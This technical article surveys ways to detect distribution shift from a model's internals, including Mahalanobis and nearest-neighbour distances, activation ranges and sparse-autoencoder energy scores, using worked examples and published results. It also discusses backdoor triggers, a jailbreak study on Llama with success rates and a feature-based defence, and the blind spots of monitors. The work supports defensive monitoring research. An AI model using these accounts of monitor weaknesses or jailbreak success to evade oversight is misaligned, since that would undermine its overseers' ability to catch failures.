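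A measurement can still be useful without identifying the mechanism correctly. In the parentheses experiment, models with heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. This was true even of a type of head that worked against the rule, since models followed the rule better when the researchers disabled those heads' attention patterns. The presence of the heads was therefore a reliable sign that a model would apply the rule, even though they did not cause it to. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found this by comparing many small models on a task with known rules, which the operator of a single large model cannot do.

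### Four test cases

The cases below show how the two definitions differ. The monitor columns assume each monitor measures what it should, and the last column gives the response an operator would want.

| Case | Example | Input monitor | Processing monitor | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange input, usual handling | a simple sum in alternating capitals, solved as usual | alarm | silence | silence |
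| Ordinary-looking input, unusual handling | a photograph with a small backdoor trigger | silence | alarm | alarm |
| Usual handling that is now wrong | a long nested list given to the bracket counter | depends on the input | silence | alarm |
| Unusual handling that is right | a sound new solution to a new problem | depends on the input | alarm | silence |

The argument for defining shift by how the model processes the input rests on strange inputs that the model processes as usual and ordinary-looking inputs that it processes unusually. The landing monitor is meant to detect the second kind, because an image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the features the model relies on are missing.

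The other two cases count against the definition. If the model processes an input in its usual way but the result is now wrong, the definition misses the failure, and measuring the same processing better will not fix this. If the model processes an input in an unusual way and the result is right, the definition produces a false alarm. ARC gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond and never encountered a thief in training. If it stops one with a clever defence, a monitor may flag this as readily as tampering with the cameras. A more sensitive monitor can produce more false alarms, because it distinguishes more kinds of good behaviour from those in the reference set.

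### Shapes and backgrounds

In the following example, the same lack of a warning can be right for one model and wrong for another. Each image contains a shape s on a background b. Both take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, representing, for example, a circle or square for the shape and grass or sand for the background. The correct label is the shape. The two values agree in 95% of training images but in only 50% of images after deployment.

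Shape and background are each still +1 half the time, but the share of images in which they disagree has risen from 5% to 50%, so their joint distribution has shifted. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability two distributions assign to any one event, is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. An input monitor that compares whole images will raise an alarm once it has seen enough of them.

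Suppose the model has a single hidden number h, which it also gives as its answer. If the trained model uses only the shape, then h = s, and the model is right on every image in training and in use. Since h is +1 half the time in both settings, a monitor of h correctly raises no alarm.

If the model instead uses only the background, then h = b, and its accuracy falls from 95% to chance, 50%. Its hidden state is still +1 half the time, so a monitor of h again detects no change. This is a simple version of the tank detector's error, in which the model handles the input as usual but that handling is now wrong.

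Neither monitor distinguishes the sound model from the broken one, because the input monitor raises an alarm for both and the hidden-state monitor raises one for neither. Monitoring attributions does not help either, because the background model's attributions fall entirely on the background in both training and use, so they do not shift. A developer could still have used attributions before deployment to discover that the model relied on the background. But the developer would have been examining the mechanism itself, not a change in it, and would have needed to know that backgrounds do not reliably predict shapes to recognize the problem.

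The result also depends on what the summary includes. A third model might store both s and b in its hidden layer but use only s for its answer. This model is always right, but its activations still shift by the full 0.45, causing a false alarm. Attributions to the output avoid this because the background contributes nothing to the answer. Mougan and colleagues make the same point about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A feature that never changes the prediction has a Shapley value of zero, however much its distribution shifts.

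### The limit set by the inputs

A model's processing can shift less than its inputs, as h did, but it cannot shift more. For a fixed model, φ_f(x) depends only on x. Any statement about the processing, such as "this neuron is above 2", is therefore also a statement about the input, because the weights determine which inputs make it true. The largest difference in probability over statements about the processing cannot exceed the largest over all statements about the input. Write P for the distribution of reference inputs, Q for the distribution of new ones, and TV for total variation distance:

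TV(φ_f(P), φ_f(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

This is a case of the data processing inequality. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the inequality for a family of distances between distributions and for randomized processing steps. Any monitor's detection rate minus its false alarm rate is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the summaries it uses. When that distance is zero, as it was for h, the monitor can do no better than guess.

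*Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) shows that a summary loses nothing, meaning the two sides are equal, if it is invertible or if it preserves the ratio of the two probabilities for every input. In the example, recording only the shape preserves none of the 0.45, while recording only whether shape and background agree preserves all of it, although this discards which shape the image contains.

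A summary of the inputs can make a shift easier to find from a limited sample, although it adds no information. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 samples of two variables before and after a correlation of 0.2 appeared between them. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each variable alone found no difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The same test on the attributions of a model fitted to the variables' product gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Attributions combine the variables, so testing one attribution at a time can detect the change. This result is consistent with the limit because the inputs had shifted jointly, and a simple check of their correlation would have found the shift.

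Choosing φ therefore means choosing which differences to ignore, and a trained network has already discarded some of them. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under idealised training on data from a single domain, such as one kind of medical scan, a classifier's representation retains no information about the domain. In one test, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits. The paper's remedy was to filter inputs using representations from another, pretrained network. This works, but it measures how the pretrained network, rather than the classifier, processes the input.

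Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a distance-based detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. To estimate how much information was missing in larger models, they trained a linear classifier on the last-layer activations of both normal and foreign images, which no real monitor could do. On a hard set of foreign images, the AUROC was below 0.95 even for the largest model. A nonlinear classifier or an earlier layer might recover some of the missing information.

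They conclude that such detectors measure the wrong thing, since unusual activations are not the same as a foreign input. A defender of the processing definition can reply that the aim is to detect unusual processing, not foreign inputs. This reply works for harmless differences but not for the dogs, because the network has no correct label to give them, however familiar its processing looks.

The limit applies to a fixed model. If an operator retrains the network or a fault corrupts its weights, φ_f(x) can change while the inputs stay the same, and a processing monitor can detect this change but an input monitor cannot. For a language model, x also has to include the text generated so far, since each new word depends on that text.

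No version of the definition covers concept shift, in which the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs does not. The right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so there is no shift in any activation, feature, attribution or circuit. Detecting concept shift requires information about the correct answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) accordingly defines a harmful shift as an excessive loss of performance, whether or not the inputs or the model's internals have changed.

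## Unfamiliar activations: judging single inputs by distance in hidden layers

The most direct processing summary φ_f(x) is h, the activations of one hidden layer. Engineers usually take h from a classifier's last hidden layer, just before the logits (the raw scores for each class). An activation-based detector gives a new input a higher score the farther its h is from the h of the reference inputs. Researchers measure this distance in several ways, and the choice greatly affects the results.

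Simpler detectors use only the logits. The standard one converts them into probabilities and flags an input if the highest probability is low, so it misses any foreign input that the network classifies with confidence.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to single inputs. For each class c, they averaged h over the training inputs of that class to get a mean μ_c. They then pooled the classes to estimate one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much activations spread around their class mean in each direction. The squared distance from an input to class c is

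d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the score s(x) is the smallest d_c(x) over all classes. An input therefore counts as unfamiliar only if it is far from every class.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the activations of one class have mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1 for the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second, because the second neuron's activation is rarely that far from its mean.

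This score depends less on the choice of coordinates than input density does. Multiplying one neuron's output by ten, or applying any other invertible linear map to h, changes the means and covariance matrix correspondingly, so every distance stays the same. Nonlinear changes of coordinates can still alter the ranking of inputs.

The method assumes that the activations for each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by showing that it would give the probability of each class given h exactly the form that a classifier's last layer computes. The converse doesn't hold, so a good classifier need not have Gaussian activations. As a check, they assigned each test image to the class with the smallest d_c(x), which was about as accurate as using the network's own answer.

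They also tested the score on CIFAR-10 photographs against house numbers, the pair on which generative models assign higher density to the house numbers, even though those are the unfamiliar images. The score's AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the highest class probability. Combining scores from several layers and altering each input very slightly in the direction that lowers its score raised the AUROC to 0.991. In practice, the alteration separated the two groups further.

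### Why the length of an activation matters

The score works well on some networks and badly on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two networks, each with its threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. The network with 87.1% accuracy on its own task accepted 58.2% of foreign images, while the one with 84.5% accuracy accepted only 31.3%.

They traced the difference to the length of h (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the first network, lengths varied far more than the Gaussian assumption allows, both between and within classes. Inputs with short activations got low scores whether or not they were foreign. Plain black or single-coloured images produce short activations, so the detector often treated them as normal.

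For example, suppose two classes have means (10, 0) and (0, 10), and Σ is the identity matrix. A blank image with h = (1, 1) has a squared distance of 81 + 1 = 82 from either mean. A vivid image of the first class with h = (22, 0) has a squared distance of 144 from its class mean, so it is judged more unfamiliar than the blank image. If the engineer first divides every activation by its length, the vivid image matches its class mean and scores 0, while the blank image scores about 0.59.

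Müller and Hein apply this division before estimating the means and covariance. Across 44 ImageNet models and five sets of foreign images, it cut the average share of foreign images that passed from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% when the highest probability was the score. Normalising worsened the results on only three of the 44 models, two of which already had well-behaved lengths. They also tested three networks on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, counting a failure whenever more than 10% of a kind passed. The original score failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds on the three networks respectively, and the new score failed on none.

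### Nearest neighbours

A detector can avoid the Gaussian assumption by measuring the distance to individual reference inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every activation to length 1 and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest reference activation. With k above 1, a single stray reference input nearby cannot by itself make a new input look normal.

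*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from the same distances among the reference inputs. With 10,000 reference inputs and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance.

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors disagree when a class has more than one cluster. Suppose half of a class's activations lie near −3 and half near 3 on some axis. Their mean is about 0 and their variance about 9. An input at 0 gets a Mahalanobis score of about 0, while ordinary members of the class score about 1. Its nearest reference activation is about 3 units away, so a nearest-neighbour detector flags it.

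This flexibility requires more memory. For a million training images and a layer of 1,024 neurons, the nearest-neighbour method stores about a billion numbers, while Mahalanobis distance needs about two million for 1,000 classes. The flexibility also did not improve detection on average in Müller and Hein's comparison, where nearest neighbours failed to flag 48.9% of foreign images.

### Activation ranges

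*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) uses a cruder summary that needs no distances. For each neuron, it records a low and a high quantile of the activations on clean data, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles. A new input's score is the number of neurons whose activations fall outside the range between them.

At those percentiles, each neuron falls outside its range on about 2% of clean inputs. With 2,000 neurons, a clean input has about 40 out-of-range neurons on average. Hinkamp and colleagues suggest an alarm threshold such as 10% of the neurons, or 200 here. The counting happens while the model computes its answer and adds almost no time.

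Scoring inputs by activation ranges gave an average AUROC of at least 0.79 on 12 tabular datasets for every network size tested, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 separate anomaly detectors. On recordings of city noise with gunshots as the anomaly, the average was between 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative. The comparison does not include Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores on the same activations, so it does not show that ranges summarise a hidden layer better than those scores do.

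Because the method checks one neuron at a time, it can miss unusual combinations. Take two neurons that each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both within each neuron's usual range, but the second is unusual because the two neurons almost never differ by that much. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is about 1 for the first and 20 for the second.

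Hinkamp and colleagues also ran the detector on untrained networks. It already beat nearly all the alternatives on the tabular data, and training the networks improved it further. An untrained network has learned nothing about its task, and its activations are random mixtures of the inputs passed through a simple nonlinear function. A detector's success at spotting anomalies is therefore weak evidence that it tracks what the model has learned to do.

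### Which layer to read

Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often detected foreign images better than the last one. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). They froze a vision transformer, an image model built like the transformers used for text, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's activations. The probe shows how easily a layer's activations separate the classes of a new dataset.

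The further a dataset was from the training images, the worse the final layers did compared with the middle ones. Fine-tuning the network on each dataset made the final layers the best. The researchers suggest that late layers specialise in the training task.

The best place to read within a layer also depended on the shift. On images with added Gaussian noise, the best accuracy was 61.9% using activations inside the MLP and 58.2% using the layer's output. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the output did better, at 92.1% compared with 85.3% inside the MLP. An engineer who does not know what shift to expect therefore cannot know the best place to read. Early layers also stay closer to the pixels, so a detector that relies on them recovers information that the last layer has lost but moves back towards judging an input by its appearance.

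### How training changes detection

Most researchers test a new detector on one or two standard networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. All 56 had the same architecture and training images (ImageNet) but different training methods. The foreign images came from eight datasets, ranging from objects similar to the training classes to handwritten digits and synthetic noise.

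Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting foreign inputs only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, 76.19%, though many researchers had assumed this was true in general. Among models below that level, AUROC rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38), and among models at or above it, AUROC fell slightly (−0.08). Most of the models below the baseline had been trained to resist adversarial attacks. The models above it had been trained with newer techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. These techniques squeeze the activations into a smaller region, where those of familiar and foreign images overlap more.

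The average decline was slight, but detectors differed greatly. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of foreign data and 21% to the particular pairing of detector and model, more than to either the detector or the model alone. The detector with the best average rank, SCALE, rescales the activations before computing a score from the output. It did best on the original ResNet-50 and much worse on some others. GRAM, which uses statistics of activations from shallow to deep layers, was nearly as good on average and more consistent.

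The study also measured how well the detectors predict the model's mistakes. None of the foreign images belonged to a class the model had learned, so it misclassified all of them. It also misclassified some familiar images, and a monitor should ideally catch both kinds of mistake. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Foreign images vs familiar ones classified correctly | Foreign images vs familiar ones classified wrongly | Wrong vs correct answers on familiar images |
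|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

GRAM separates foreign images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the model classified the familiar ones correctly. But it is no better than chance at finding the model's mistakes on familiar images. By its measure, the model processes those images as usual. The model's highest class probability is much better at finding these mistakes, but it confuses them with foreign images.

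Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found that simple probability scores were best at catching mistakes on familiar images. For foreign images, the best of their 22 scores depended on the network and on how foreign the images were. Scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive on convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, as the images became more foreign. On vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an activation lies outside the main directions of the training data.

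Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to choose a detector without any foreign data. As training continues, the activations of each class tend to bunch around their mean, a pattern called neural collapse. They trained a predictor to turn eight measurements of this collapse into a shortlist of detectors. On a convolutional network left out of the predictor's training, the best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best available one than any single fixed choice did, closing 55% to 80% of the gap. On transformers and a set of ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so operators of those models still have to test detectors on examples of the foreign inputs they expect.

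### The case against classifier features

Li and colleagues, whose network had activations that did not distinguish dogs from cats, argue that better detectors will not solve the problem. They object that unusual activations are not the same as a foreign input. This objection also applies to logit scores, since a low probability only shows that the model does not strongly favor one of its classes.

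A cat–dog classifier has no reason to learn about wings or engines, so it may give an aeroplane activations similar to a cat's. If an unfamiliar input has the same activations as a familiar one, no distance between activations can separate them. Detectors based on the logits fail too, because the network computes its logits from the same activations.

Even when the activations differ, a distance may not reveal the difference. Suppose h has 500 independent directions, each scaled to variance 1, and foreign inputs differ from normal ones only by a shift of 4 in one direction. For normal inputs, the squared distance averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 32. The shift adds only 16 on average, or half a standard deviation, so the distance has an AUROC of about 0.64. A detector that used only the shifted direction would exceed 0.99.

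Li and colleagues measured this effect on four ImageNet networks. They used both normal and foreign images to find the main directions of variation, then kept however many gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. A real monitor could not do this because it has no foreign images in advance. On one vision transformer, choosing directions to suit one foreign dataset made detection worse on two others.

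Some of the improvement may be possible without foreign data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the main directions of the training activations, which improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, though it was still not among the leading detectors.

Logit scores can also mislead when an input is normal but ambiguous. If an ImageNet photograph contains several objects, the model may be unsure which to name. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate such photographs from foreign images, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. The models also classified many foreign images of striped textures with confidence. Text has the same problem. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own kind of data, but when the threshold let 95% of normal sentence pairs through, about 95% of the pairs from another dataset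 passed too.

### Why the usual repairs fall short

Larger models trained on more images learn more features, and detection improves, but Li and colleagues found that it improves very slowly for foreign images similar to the training classes. The best practical detector still performed worse than their linear classifier, which had seen foreign images in training. Choosing directions with hindsight closed much of this gap, which suggests that large models often represent the difference but standard distances obscure it by combining it with others. Some of the apparent benefit of scale came from pretraining on a larger collection that included the "foreign" classes, so they were no longer new to the model.

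Hybrid scores combine activations with logits because each might catch inputs the other misses. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to the highest class probability. The sum helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on two other foreign datasets. Both parts of a hybrid score depend on the same last-layer activations, so combining them cannot help when the activations of familiar and foreign inputs overlap.

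Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer adds a set of foreign images and trains the model to give every class equal probability on them:

loss = error on normal images + α × distance from equal probabilities on foreign images

Here α is the weight on the second part. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training this way improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the foreign photographs used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar objects with a changed appearance, because the model had learned to make uncertain predictions on a wide range of images.

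Adding an "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The model correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

This evidence is strongest for detectors that read the last layer of a classifier with a fixed list of classes. It shows that a good result on one kind of foreign input is a poor predictor of the result on another. It does not rule out useful detection, since Müller and Hein's best network let only 18.4% of foreign images through on a carefully cleaned test set.

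### Is the aeroplane out of distribution?

The same reasoning applies to the aeroplane as to the dogs. Under the processing definition, the aeroplane is in distribution because the model handles it as a cat, so a low distance score is correct.

Li and colleagues' own reasoning gives this reply some support: nearly every new input differs from all the reference inputs, so a detector has to ignore most differences. They imagine reference data with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of individual breeds would make any dog look 100 times as unusual as any cat, which doesn't help detect other animals. Under the processing definition, the network's own processing determines which differences count.

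This is sometimes what an operator wants. Designers build image networks to give the same answer wherever an object appears in the picture, so an alarm every time an object moved would be a nuisance. Li and colleagues likewise say that many users would prefer a model that handles a new hospital's images to one that only flags them.

The answer "cat" is still wrong, and this measure cannot detect the error. If the aeroplane's activations at some layer exactly match those of a cat, neither a better distance measure nor a later layer can tell the two apart. The operator has to check an earlier layer, the input itself or a different network, and must still decide which differences matter.

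### What is encoded and what is used

The reply also assumes that activations record how the model handles an input. They record what the model represents at one point in its computation, and the model may not use all of that information. For example, the model described earlier stored the background but answered from the shape. In the two-neuron example, suppose the next layer outputs "cat" whenever the first neuron is positive and does not use the second. The activations (1, 0) and (1, 2) then lead to the same answer by the same rule, but their Mahalanobis scores are 0.25 and 16.25.

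Conversely, replacing the output layer's weights may change the network's answer to every question without changing any score computed from the hidden layers. The most successful version of Mahalanobis distance creates another mismatch by dividing activations by their length. This discards information that affects the output, since longer activations generally make the model more confident.

Linear probes have the same limitation. When a probe recovers a flower's species from a frozen network's activations, the information must be present in them, but the probe turns it into an answer, and the network itself may not use it. Rewriting h as SAE features can make its contents easier to name, but doesn't show which of them the model uses. To find that out, a researcher has to follow the connections that take h as input or use activation patching.

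## Unfamiliar features: sparse autoencoders as a measure of shift

Unlike a distance between activations, the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might identify what is unusual about an input, because people can name many of them. Suresh and colleagues use these features to score individual texts. They count a text as unfamiliar to the model if representing its activations takes many features, especially rare ones, or if the features reproduce the activations badly.

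### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active with a positive strength. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. There are many more features than numbers in h. The SAE that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has 65,536 features for a layer of 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts W, b and D on a large collection of activations to minimise

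loss = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty explains why unusual inputs should stand out. Suppose two neurons often have equal activations, as in h = (1, 1). Two features, one for each neuron, reproduce h exactly with strengths that add up to 2. A single feature along the diagonal does the same with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Training therefore tends to give common patterns their own directions. A rare pattern such as (1, 0.2) gets no direction of its own, so the SAE has to combine the diagonal feature with the one for the first neuron, leave an error, or both.

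Suresh and colleagues describe this in terms of code length, since an unlikely activation takes more bits to describe. The input score −log p(x) uses the same idea, and it fails when unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. An SAE score might fail in the same way on very plain or repetitive text, which could need few features even when it is rare. The experiments by Suresh and colleagues do not settle this, because their unfamiliar texts (misspelled stories, poems, Shakespeare, faulty transcripts) are all more irregular than the text they are compared with.

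### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs of an unusual activation in one number, the energy score:

F = ‖h − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, so the first term is about 1 for a typical activation. The value pᵢ is the share of the training data on which feature i is active. The logarithm is the log odds against that feature being active, so a rare feature adds more than a common one of the same strength.

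Take an invented layer of four neurons with h = (2, 1, 0.5, 1), and an SAE with only three features, which copy the first three neurons. The reconstruction is (2, 1, 0.5, 0) and the squared error is 1. If s is 0.5, the first term is 2. The second term depends on how rare the features are:

| Feature | Strength | Active on | Log odds against | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 20% of training data | 1.39 | 2.77 |
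| Second | 1 | 1% | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.45 |

The contributions add up to 10.8, and the energy is 12.8. The third feature has a quarter of the first one's strength but adds more to the score.

Oddly, the formula gives a negative weight to any feature that is active more than half the time, so the more strongly such a feature activates, the lower the energy. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines SAE features that are active more than 10% of the time. At 10% the weight is still +2.2, but at 90% it is −2.2. The energy also depends on the length of the activation, as Mahalanobis distance does. Doubling h in the example raises the energy from 12.8 to 29.6, although the mixture of features stays the same.

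### Typos

It is hard to say which texts are unfamiliar to a large language model, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories. GPT-4 wrote these simple stories, which should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word was split into tokens. The researchers then added one typo each to a chosen share of the words, by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a character with one from a nearby key or changing capitals.

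The number of distinct features active over a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, layer 6 had nearly 30% more active features than for the clean text. Mean energy was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for stories with typos in half the words. It was 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, so energy also responds to style.

For a more realistic test, they added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. With more typos, accuracy kept falling and the number of active features in layer 19 kept rising. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9% at the same 5% typo rate, but they could not count its features because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its activations.

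The Llama result is a correlation between averages. Typos raise the number of features and lower accuracy, but the study does not report whether Llama is wrong more often on the questions with the most extra features. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious, but Llama's training data probably contained many typos, so some of those features may correctly represent a misspelling.

The size of the drop also depends on the benchmark. On a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models have seen in training, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%, while the number of features rose by about 10%. This drop in accuracy was half the one that a few typos caused on the original benchmark. One possible explanation is that typos interfere with the recall of memorised questions.

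### Choosing training examples by energy

Suresh and colleagues also tested whether energy identifies the texts a model can learn the most from. They sorted misspelled stories into ten equal groups by energy, fine-tuned a copy of the small GPT-2 on each group, and tested every copy on misspelled stories of all energy levels. Copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile of energy had a loss more than 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest-energy tenth. The table compares energy with Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are.

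| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words | Best group's loss, as a share of the lowest group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 | 96.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 | 98.1% |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 | 99.7% |

At 20% typos, energy and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only −0.07, so they flagged largely different texts.

The fine-tuning result goes beyond the correlation on MMLU. Every group had the same share of misspelled words, so energy must have reflected something else that affects learning. The result still does not show that extra features cause errors. The same selection brought only minimal gains on Llama, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to Llama's much broader training.

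### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 9,938 of them, and it complied with 46%. They compared the successful jailbreaks with the failed ones, so the reference set is harmful requests that the model refused, not ordinary prompts.

At the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated more features overall than failed ones. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average, and failed jailbreaks activated 5.3. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers picked the features, since features that correlate with success are bound to be more active in successful prompts. The count of extra features was a weak detector. It classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly, while always guessing "failed" would have been right for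 54%.

The researchers then trained small additions to the attention layers before layer 19, so that successful jailbreaks would produce the average feature strengths of failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, compliance fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

This is causal evidence that the activations at layer 19 affect whether Llama refuses, but much weaker evidence that unfamiliar features made the jailbreaks work. The training target was the whole average state that precedes a refusal, which presumably includes whatever leads the model to refuse. Moving a prompt towards that state could restore the refusal even if the extra features had not contributed to the jailbreak. An experiment that removed only the extra features would help separate the two explanations.

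A similar doubt applies to the test on faulty speech transcripts. The same method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.5% to 58.3% for the transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% for the clean text. The gap shrank by only about one percentage point, so most of the improvement had little to do with the shift.

### Comparing features in image models

Many SAEs keep only the k strongest features of each activation and set the rest to zero, so the number of active features is fixed and cannot signal a shift. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use SAEs of this type on image classifiers and look at which features are active. Their score is the cosine similarity between an image's feature strengths and the average strengths for the class the model predicts, averaged over several layers. A low score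 marks the image as out-of-distribution. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so scaling all of an image's feature strengths equally does not change the score.

On a vision transformer, the score had an average AUROC of 0.924 over eight sets of foreign images, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50 it barely beat the best alternative, at 0.896 against 0.893, and on the set most similar to the training classes it did worse than the highest logit (0.643 against 0.725). The better results may not be due entirely to the features. When Karmacharya and colleagues added intermediate layers to a nearest-neighbour detector, it improved even more than their score did.

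The features make an alarm easier to investigate. The researchers had a vision-language model label each feature and judge whether the labels of an image's strongest features matched the image. The labels matched familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. A mismatch in a late layer may have begun in an earlier one, so it does not show where the problem started.

### When the dictionary is at fault

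A high reconstruction error may mean that the model is doing something new, or it may mean that the SAE's training data contained nothing similar. The reference set for the energy score is the data used to fit the SAE, which can be much narrower than the model's own training data. The Llama SAE, for instance, was trained on chat conversations. A legal contract might score high because contracts are rare in chats, even if Llama handles them routinely.

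Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure how well a dictionary fits new data. They take the r directions that capture most of the model's activations on that data, and the r main directions of the dictionary. If Π_new and Π_dict are the projections onto these two sets of directions, then

gap = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

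The gap ranges from zero, when the two sets span the same space, to √(2r), when they are perpendicular. For r = 64, the maximum is about 11.3. Lim and colleagues prove that a larger gap raises the minimum error of projecting activations onto the dictionary's directions.

On GPT-2 small, the gap for a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that reproduces an MLP's output from its input) was 5.89 on text like its training data, 6.17 on newer web text and 9.79 on financial filings. For an SAE, the gap was already 9.76 on familiar text and rose only to 10.98 on the filings, so a poor fit is not always a result of the shift.

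Lim and colleagues repair the dictionary by rotating it towards the new directions and refitting it, without changing the model or the encoder. In one example, GPT-2 reads a prompt whose next word is "American". The researchers measured how much three active transcoder features raised the model's scores for 20 nationalities compared with ten unrelated words. The original dictionary gave a total of −0.55, as if the features worked against naming a nationality. After the repair, the same features at the same strengths gave +1.39, a difference that came entirely from the dictionary.

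The example is extreme because the researchers picked those three features for their effect after the repair. When they picked features using familiar text and averaged over many new prompts, the nationality score rose only from 1.31 to 1.39, and individual contributions kept their sign in 94.4% of cases.

An operator could check a high energy score by refitting the dictionary on new activations and seeing whether the error disappears. If it does, the old dictionary fit the new data poorly. But the model might still be doing something new, because a refitted dictionary would also learn the directions of a new computation that the model used regularly.

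### Features as monitors

An operator can also watch a few features with a known meaning. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tried this with GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". For each of 16 names, an SAE trained on such sentences had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the giver's name.

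Ten of these features served as monitors for the name the model was about to produce. Each had an AUROC of 1.00, even when Munigety substituted new places and objects or reworded the sentence. However, the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 3% with the new places and objects, and to 4% with the rewording. The AUROC test was also easy, because sentences where the monitored name was not the answer did not contain that name at all, so searching the text for it would have worked just as well.

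Removing a feature's contribution cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.89 logits on familiar sentences, but by only 0.42 on reworded ones. The features themselves were only 10% to 20% weaker on the reworded sentences. A monitor would therefore have detected nearly the same features, even though their effect on the answer had roughly halved.

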